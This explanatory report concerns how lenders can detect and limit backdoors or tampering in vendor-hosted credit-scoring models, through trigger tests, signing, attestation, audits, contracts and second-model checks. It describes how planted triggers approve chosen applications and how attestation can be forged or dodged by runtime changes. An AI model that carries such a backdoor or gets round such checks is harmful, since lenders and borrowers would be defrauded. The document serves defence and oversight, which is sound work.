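Even a vendor with full access can take weeks to explain a change in its model's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected its Claude language models in August and September of that year. Anthropic had the weights, the server logs and the engineers who had made the changes, and nobody was trying to deceive it.

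On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A software update at about the same time exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable next token. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers worsened the routing error, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak on 31 August.

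Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation late in the month and published its explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the routing error began. The incident's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that Anthropic had announced finding the causes only five days earlier.

Several things slowed the investigation. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, and some users saw no problem. The routing error tended to affect the same people repeatedly, because the system usually sent follow-up requests to the same server.

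The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the update there as a precaution. They had unknowingly hidden the bug in December 2024 with a workaround for a different problem, and it reappeared when they removed the workaround.

Some users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately reduced quality to save computing power. The company denied ever doing so, and its detailed account makes the denial credible, but customers could not check it themselves. A backdoor that affected one request in 2,000 would have produced far fewer complaints than these faults did.

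### Drift, error or sabotage

Suppose a lender has found a suspicious group of loans. To work out the cause, it needs evidence from several organisations.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Drift | Error | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' details over time | Lender | The mix of applicants has changed | No matching change | No matching change |
| New scores for old applications | Lender | Same as before | Often different | Possibly different only with the trigger |
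| Record of updates and settings | Vendor | No relevant change | An approved change just before the trouble | Perhaps an unapproved change |
| Fingerprints of the approved and running models | Vendor | Match | Usually match | Differ if someone altered the stored weights after approval |
| Login and access records | Vendor | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual | Perhaps an intruder, or an employee acting without permission |
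| Training examples and who added them | Vendor or upstream developer | Nothing unusual | Perhaps careless labels | Perhaps examples that link the trigger to approval |
| Who received the money | Lender, other banks and police | Unconnected people | Usually unconnected people | Perhaps a connected group |

The lender can test for a backdoor without the vendor's help by removing a feature that the suspicious applications share but that should not affect the decision, then resubmitting them. The model should still approve the loans if the fraudsters only forged payslips, but refuse them if the feature was a trigger. The lender can then add the feature to other people's refused applications and see whether the model approves them.

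This would prove that the model had a fault, but not that anyone had planted it. Ordinary models have natural backdoors, and a fraud ring might have found one by trial and error. Linked bank accounts would show that the ring had exploited the fault. Investigators would need the vendor's or upstream developer's records to find out who created it.

The vendor may prefer an innocent explanation, since an error is less embarrassing than a break-in. Besides the two Grok incidents already described, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues count a third in 2025, which xAI blamed on a bad update rather than a rogue employee. All three involved altered instructions, and outsiders had to rely on xAI to learn which changes were deliberate. A lender would be in the same position unless its contract gave it or an independent investigator access to the vendor's records.

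## What customers can verify, demand and limit

A contract can give a lender access to the vendor's records, but only if the lender negotiates this before anything goes wrong. The lender also has to trust the vendor to keep to the contract. A few technical measures let the lender check a vendor's claim for itself. Others limit the losses a tampered model can cause, even if nobody ever finds the backdoor.

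### Signatures, parts lists and attestation

In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing models. A program calculates a fingerprint for each file in the model's folder and lists the fingerprints in a *manifest*. The developer signs it with a secret key or through a service that ties the signature to the developer's account and records it in a public log. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the fingerprints and compare them with the manifest. The manifest can also cover the wrapper and its settings, which Arif and colleagues altered in their attack, but the signer can leave files out.

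A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since the developer signed them, but they could already have been compromised by then, as Orion customers discovered. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) makes this point about signatures and fingerprints in supply-chain guidance it wrote with agencies in seven other countries.

A lender can't calculate the fingerprint of a hosted model, but it can ask the vendor to send one with every release, which takes both sides almost no effort. Although the lender can't check the fingerprint when it arrives, an investigator can use it after an incident. If the vendor hands over a file and calls it the January version, the investigator can tell whether it is the file the vendor fingerprinted in January, because nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. A match doesn't prove that the vendor was running that file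 in January.

An *AI bill of materials* lists what went into a model, such as the base model and its version, the datasets, the software and the licences. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software parts lists, now have fields for models and training data. The Australian agency and its partners advise organisations to require such a list from suppliers. The list is most useful after someone has discovered a problem elsewhere. If an upstream developer announced that one of its base models was compromised, a lender with the list could check in minutes whether its credit model was built on that base model, much as Orion customers could check their version number.

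The vendor usually writes the list of training data itself, so an error or a lie in it can go unnoticed. An entry such as "public web text" also doesn't show whether that text includes a few hundred poisoned pages.

*Remote attestation* comes closest to letting a lender check the running model directly. It uses processors that can run a program in memory that the machine's owner can't ordinarily read or change.

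1. The lender sends the vendor's server a random number.
2. The processor took a fingerprint of the software when it started. It puts this fingerprint, the random number and a new encryption key into a short report, and signs the report with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The lender checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It also checks the random number, which prevents the vendor from reusing an old report, and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it approved.
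4. If everything matches, the lender encrypts its applications so that only the protected program can read them.

Comparing the server's fingerprint at startup with that of the approved version would reveal an intruder's earlier edits to the stored weights, provided the fingerprint covers the weights. Some systems measure only the program that loads them. The fingerprint also needs to cover the prompt and routing rules. An attack that changes a weight in memory after the measurement could still escape notice, and a malicious runtime extension would pass if it was already part of the approved version.

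Someone with physical access to a server can also forge attestation reports. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail that could do this with less than $1,000 of equipment, using secret keys extracted from current Intel and AMD processors. The vendor, or the company that houses its servers, has physical access, so attestation protects better against a remote intruder than against a dishonest vendor.

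The lender also has to know which fingerprint to accept, and it can't examine the weights to decide. An independent auditor could examine a copy of the model and give the lender the model's fingerprint. Attestation could then show that the vendor was serving the model the auditor had examined, though the auditor might have missed a backdoor.

Large cloud companies already rent out servers with processors that support attestation, and Apple has used attestation since 2024 for the servers behind some of its own AI features. A credit vendor could therefore offer it, but there seems to be no public count of how many do, and lenders will probably have to ask for it. Signing mostly helps people who download models. Hosted services commonly let customers choose a model version by name, but customers have to trust that the version stays the same, because a provider can change the configuration and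 keep the name.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

When a customer asks about security, vendors often send a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's opinion on the vendor's controls, measured against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

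A Type 2 report gives a lender useful evidence about ordinary security, such as whether a second engineer reviewed changes to the live system and whether former employees lost their access promptly. But the accountant tests the controls the vendor describes, usually on a sample, and does not search the weights for a backdoor. If the vendor describes its controls over program code but not over training examples, the report may not cover training examples at all.

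Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, as the vendor intended, so an accountant could confirm that all 10,000 applications received a score without learning that the model makes an exception for five of them.

A lender should read the system description before the auditor's opinion, to check whether the report covers the hosted model and changes to its training data. Vendors can exclude a supplier's controls from the report, so the lender should also check which suppliers are left out. These might include the upstream developer or the company that runs the servers.

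### What to put in the contract

Older contracts may not cover any of this. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a warning from the law firm Polsinelli that an existing vendor can switch the underlying model under a contract signed before the vendor used AI. The firm recommends an addendum covering notice of changes, incidents, audit rights, downstream providers and liability.

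**Pinned versions and notice.** A *pinned* version stays the same until the customer agrees to move. Pinning can delay a new backdoor, but it can't remove one that is already in the model. The stable editions of Linux did not include the XZ backdoor because their maintainers had not yet adopted the tampered release. If the credit vendor gives 30 days' notice and lets lenders move at different times, some of the 40 may still be on the old version when somebody discovers a problem. Notice also gives each lender a date to compare with any later change in its results. The contract's definition of a change should include changes to prompts, routing rules and runtime software, and the contract should allow shorter notice for urgent security fixes.

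**Old versions.** The vendor should keep each version it has served, along with the data and settings needed to retrain it, because lenders may need them to redo past decisions. Lenders also need the vendor to agree to score old applications with these versions on request, since a promise to keep the weights may not include access. For example, Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this does not give customers the right to run retired models.

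The vendor should record which model version handled each application, and by which route, in a log that its own engineers can't edit without detection. The lender should keep its own copy of every application and answer exactly as sent, which it can do without the vendor's permission.

**Audit.** An ordinary right to audit may get the lender only a meeting and a folder of policies. To look for a backdoor, an auditor needs the weights, the training records, the access logs and the running configuration. Vendors will object that their weights are trade secrets. An independent auditor could work on the vendor's premises under a confidentiality agreement and report only the findings to lenders. One audit could serve all 40 lenders. If it cost $200,000, each would pay $5,000.

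**Integrity incidents.** Contracts commonly require notice when personal data leaks. The backdoor in the running example leaks nothing, so a vendor that found it might have no duty under that clause to tell anyone. The contract should require the vendor to report any known or reasonably suspected unauthorised change to the weights, training data or serving stack. It should also require the vendor to report triggers, whether planted or accidental.

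**Liability.** Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. Suppose the vendor charges $1 per application, or $120,000 a year for one lender. Nine months of the backdoor would cost that lender $450,000, and under that limit the lender would bear nearly three-quarters of the loss. A higher limit helps only if the vendor can pay it to all 40 lenders at once.

When the model is an agent, the contract should also define what it may do. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) advises banks to make these limits testable by specifying the exact accounts and tools the agent may use and the threshold at which it must stop and ask a person. For example, a bank can directly test the limit "may not transfer more than $5,000 without approval from a named employee", whereas "assists with lending" would be hard to enforce.

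### Limiting what the model can do

The lender should enforce limits in software it controls, because an attacker who gains access to the vendor's serving stack may be able to remove any limits enforced there.

The simplest limit is a cap on the size of loan the model can approve alone. If the lender required a person to approve any loan over $5,000, the five fraudulent loans in the running example would cost it at most $25,000 a month instead of $50,000. The attacker could submit more applications, but that would take more accomplices and bank accounts and make the group easier to notice.

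Human review of larger loans helps only if the reviewer makes a real decision. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation, particularly when it is nearly always right. The lender can have reviewers decide before they see the model's decision. It can also add a few applications it knows should be refused and count how many the reviewers approve.

Making decisions easier to reverse can reduce losses further. If the lender pays out $2,000 of a $10,000 loan at once and the rest after the first repayment, a borrower who never repays anything costs the lender $2,000. The loss from five such loans a month falls to $10,000. This suits some loans better than others, because a fraudster could make the first repayment to get the other $8,000, and an honest borrower who needs a car this week will probably go to another lender. A quick appeal to a person can similarly limit the harm from wrongful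 refusals.

The lender also needs another way to make decisions if it has to switch the model off. At nearly 500 applications a working day and 15 minutes each, deciding them all by hand would take about 15 full-time staff. If a simple scorecard could settle the clearest 80%, three or four people could handle the rest. The lender should run this fallback for a day occasionally, because one that has never been used may fail when it is needed. An older version of the model on the vendor's servers isn't an independent fallback, since the same intruder may have reached it too.

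### The second-model check

A lender can have a second model score every application and have staff review those on which the two models disagree. Suppose the models disagree on 5% of 10,000 applications a month. At 15 minutes per case, staff would spend 125 hours a month reviewing 500 cases to find at most five altered decisions.

A lender worried only about wrongful approvals can review just the cases where the vendor's model approves and the second model refuses. If each model approves about 87% of applications, these cases make up about half of the disagreements, or about 250.

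The check won't catch every altered decision. Without the backdoor, the vendor's model would refuse about 1,300 applications a month, and the second model would approve about 250 (19%) of those. If the attacker's applications resemble other refused ones, the second model will also approve about one in five of them, leaving about four in five for reviewers to find.

| Decisions that staff review | Cases a month | Altered decisions among them | Cases per altered decision |
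|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All disagreements | 500 | 4 | 125 |
| Vendor's model approves, second model refuses | 250 | 4 | 62 |
| Approvals picked at random | 250 | 0.14 | 1,741 |

Reviewing the one-sided disagreements is therefore about 28 times as efficient as reviewing random approvals. The reviewer only has to notice that the applicant is a poor risk, and can do so without suspecting tampering, although forged documents might hide the risk.

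At $40 an hour, 250 reviews cost $2,500 a month. If a backdoor is operating and reviewers catch four bad $10,000 loans, they save $40,000. As a defence against backdoors alone, the reviews pay for themselves only if the chance that one is operating exceeds about 6%, and there is no public evidence that it is that high. But the reviews will also catch ordinary mistakes, and preventing one bad $10,000 loan every four months would cover their cost.

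This check assumes that the second model does not contain the same backdoor. If both vendors fine-tuned the same compromised base model, both models may approve the attacker's applications, and none of the five will appear among the disagreements. The same could happen with two models trained on the same poisoned loan records or run behind one vendor's tampered wrapper. Closely related models also tend to agree more often, which leaves fewer disagreements to review and may make the check look more reassuring. A lender should ask where each model came from before relying on a low rate of disagreement.

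The safest second model may be a simple scorecard that the lender builds from its own repayment records. It would be less accurate than the vendor's model, so staff would have more cases to review and would find fewer of the altered decisions. If the two models disagreed on 10% of applications, staff would review 500 one-sided cases and find about three of the five altered decisions. However, the scorecard could also serve as the fallback, and it would have few enough weights for a person to read.

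The eight-country guidance recommends a related approach, *ensemble methods*, in which developers train several models on different data and investigate any whose results stand out. The agencies warn that this takes extra resources and may not be practical for lower-risk uses. Ensemble methods should work best against faults that change many answers. The lender has to compare individual cases to catch a backdoor like the one in the running example.

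### Guidance from eight countries

Agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States published this guidance in October 2025 and last updated it in March 2026. Most of it concerns data and models that an organisation can hold and inspect. The agencies recommend using safe file formats, quarantining outside data, scanning for hidden malware, and keeping a register of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved.

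The PDF that NCSC-NZ published covers models on pages 10 to 13 and third-party services in a little over 200 words on page 15. The third-party section advises customers to assess a vendor's security and to put audit rights, continuity and shared responsibilities in the contract. An earlier list adds that suppliers should report incidents when they discover them. Neither explains how a customer could tell that a hosted model had changed.

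The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests using the guidance as a source of questions for vendors, which is probably its best use for a lender. One of the key questions it lists is "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?" A lender learns something useful if a vendor can't answer this in some detail.

The agencies optimistically recommend *reproducible builds*, in which a user assembles a model from its published components and checks the result against a fingerprint. This check works for packaging, but training a model twice seldom produces identical weights. The agencies also state that attackers are already poisoning training data, but do not name a victim or a model.

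### European law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. Of the laws compared here, this one addresses model backdoors most directly, but the requirement is not yet in force.

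An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that assess creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other regulated products. These dates are fixed, so late technical standards alone should not cause another delay.

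The Act will leave three gaps. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk credit category, and it does not list private insurers' handling of claims as high-risk. It covers a system put on the market before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards, so a credit model launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" describes an intruder much better than a vendor that hides a rule in its own model.

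Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including technical documentation and a public summary of their training content. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* describes the new powers of the EU's AI Office to inspect premises and demand access to systems, records and data. The Office has exclusive authority over systems built on general-purpose models where one company provides both the model and the system. That exclusive authority would not cover a credit vendor that fine-tunes another developer's model.

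The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is more useful to EU banks and insurers for now. It has applied since January 2025 and covers technology services generally, so a hosted model doesn't have to count as high-risk AI to be covered. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the financial firm rights of access, inspection and audit, notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, and a workable way to leave. Firms may share an audit. DORA's definition of an incident includes harm to the integrity of data or services, as well as leaks and outages. DORA was not written with model weights in mind, so a lender should state in the contract that its audit rights extend to them. Lenders that are not regulated as financial firms may fall outside DORA.

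### Bank guidance in the United States

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

In their new joint *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. They still say sound practice includes understanding how the vendor's model works, validating it and comparing its results with real outcomes. They also tell banks to consider the combined risk when several models rely on the same data or assumptions, which is a good reason to ask whether models share a base model.

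The guidance deals with models that are wrong or misused and does not discuss sabotage. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, and a tampered routing rule might be one. Regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls the guidance's expectations for validating vendors' models "streamlined".

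Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope. The OCC (2026) addressed them on 4 November in a framework for its examiners. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. The factors include reversibility and, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), whether a model comes from a third party.

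The framework is more relevant to backdoors than the April guidance is. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists model poisoning among the threats the framework covers. It also lists notice of AI incidents, changes to a vendor's AI, and the ability to suspend a system and reverse its actions. After an error, a bank may need to identify everyone affected and have someone independent verify the remedy. Activity outside a system's approved purpose may also count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable, as a backdoored approval usually does. But the framework creates no new requirements, and it mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do.

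A single product can fall under both documents. For example, the April guidance covers a conventional credit model, while the November framework better suits the language model that reads payslips for that model.

Examiners may press banks harder than the documents suggest. In October 2026, Khaleej Times carried a Reuters report, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, that US regulators were asking banks how they limit AI agents, audit their decisions and shut them down. Meanwhile, the same regulators have proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers with a looser version. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, the regulators want banks to match their checks to the risk of each relationship and accept that some risk will remain. Comments closed on 16 November. Like the 2023 guidance, the new version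 would not be enforceable.

### What a small lender can do

A lender with 500 applications a month can start with the measures that don't need the vendor's agreement, since it can't expect a vendor to rewrite the contract or open the model's weights.

| Measure | Needs the vendor's agreement? | Main cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every application and answer as sent | No | Storage |
| Resend old applications to check for changes | Usually not | Extra fees |
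| Cap automatic approvals | No | Staff time and slower loans |
| Pay out in stages | No | Some lost customers |
| Review disagreements with a scorecard | No | Building the scorecard, then staff time |
| Get a version number and fingerprint | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Pin versions and keep old ones | Yes | Probably a higher fee |
| Commission an independent audit | Yes | High, unless lenders share it |
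| Use attestation | Yes | Special servers and engineering, probably through a higher fee |

Several of these measures take less work for a smaller lender. With 500 applications a month and 5% disagreement, staff would have about 12 one-sided cases to review each month, which would take three hours. Resending old applications is an exception, because sending 200 every night adds 6,000 queries a month, 12 times this lender's normal volume. Sending 20 applications close to the cut-off once a week would add fewer than 100 queries a month and still reveal many changes to the model, though up to a week later.

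A small lender can use other customers' bargaining power. If the vendor also serves EU banks, it has probably already agreed to DORA's audit and notice terms, and the lender can ask for the same ones. Lenders can also act together through a trade association, and the proposed US guidance discusses consortia. The vendor may refuse one small customer's auditor but accept one who reports to all 40 customers.

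The lender should first ask the vendor to include the model's version number with every answer, because providing it takes the vendor little effort and the lender would need it in any later investigation. If the vendor refuses, the lender can still use the model to sort applications for its staff, but should not let it approve loans by itself.
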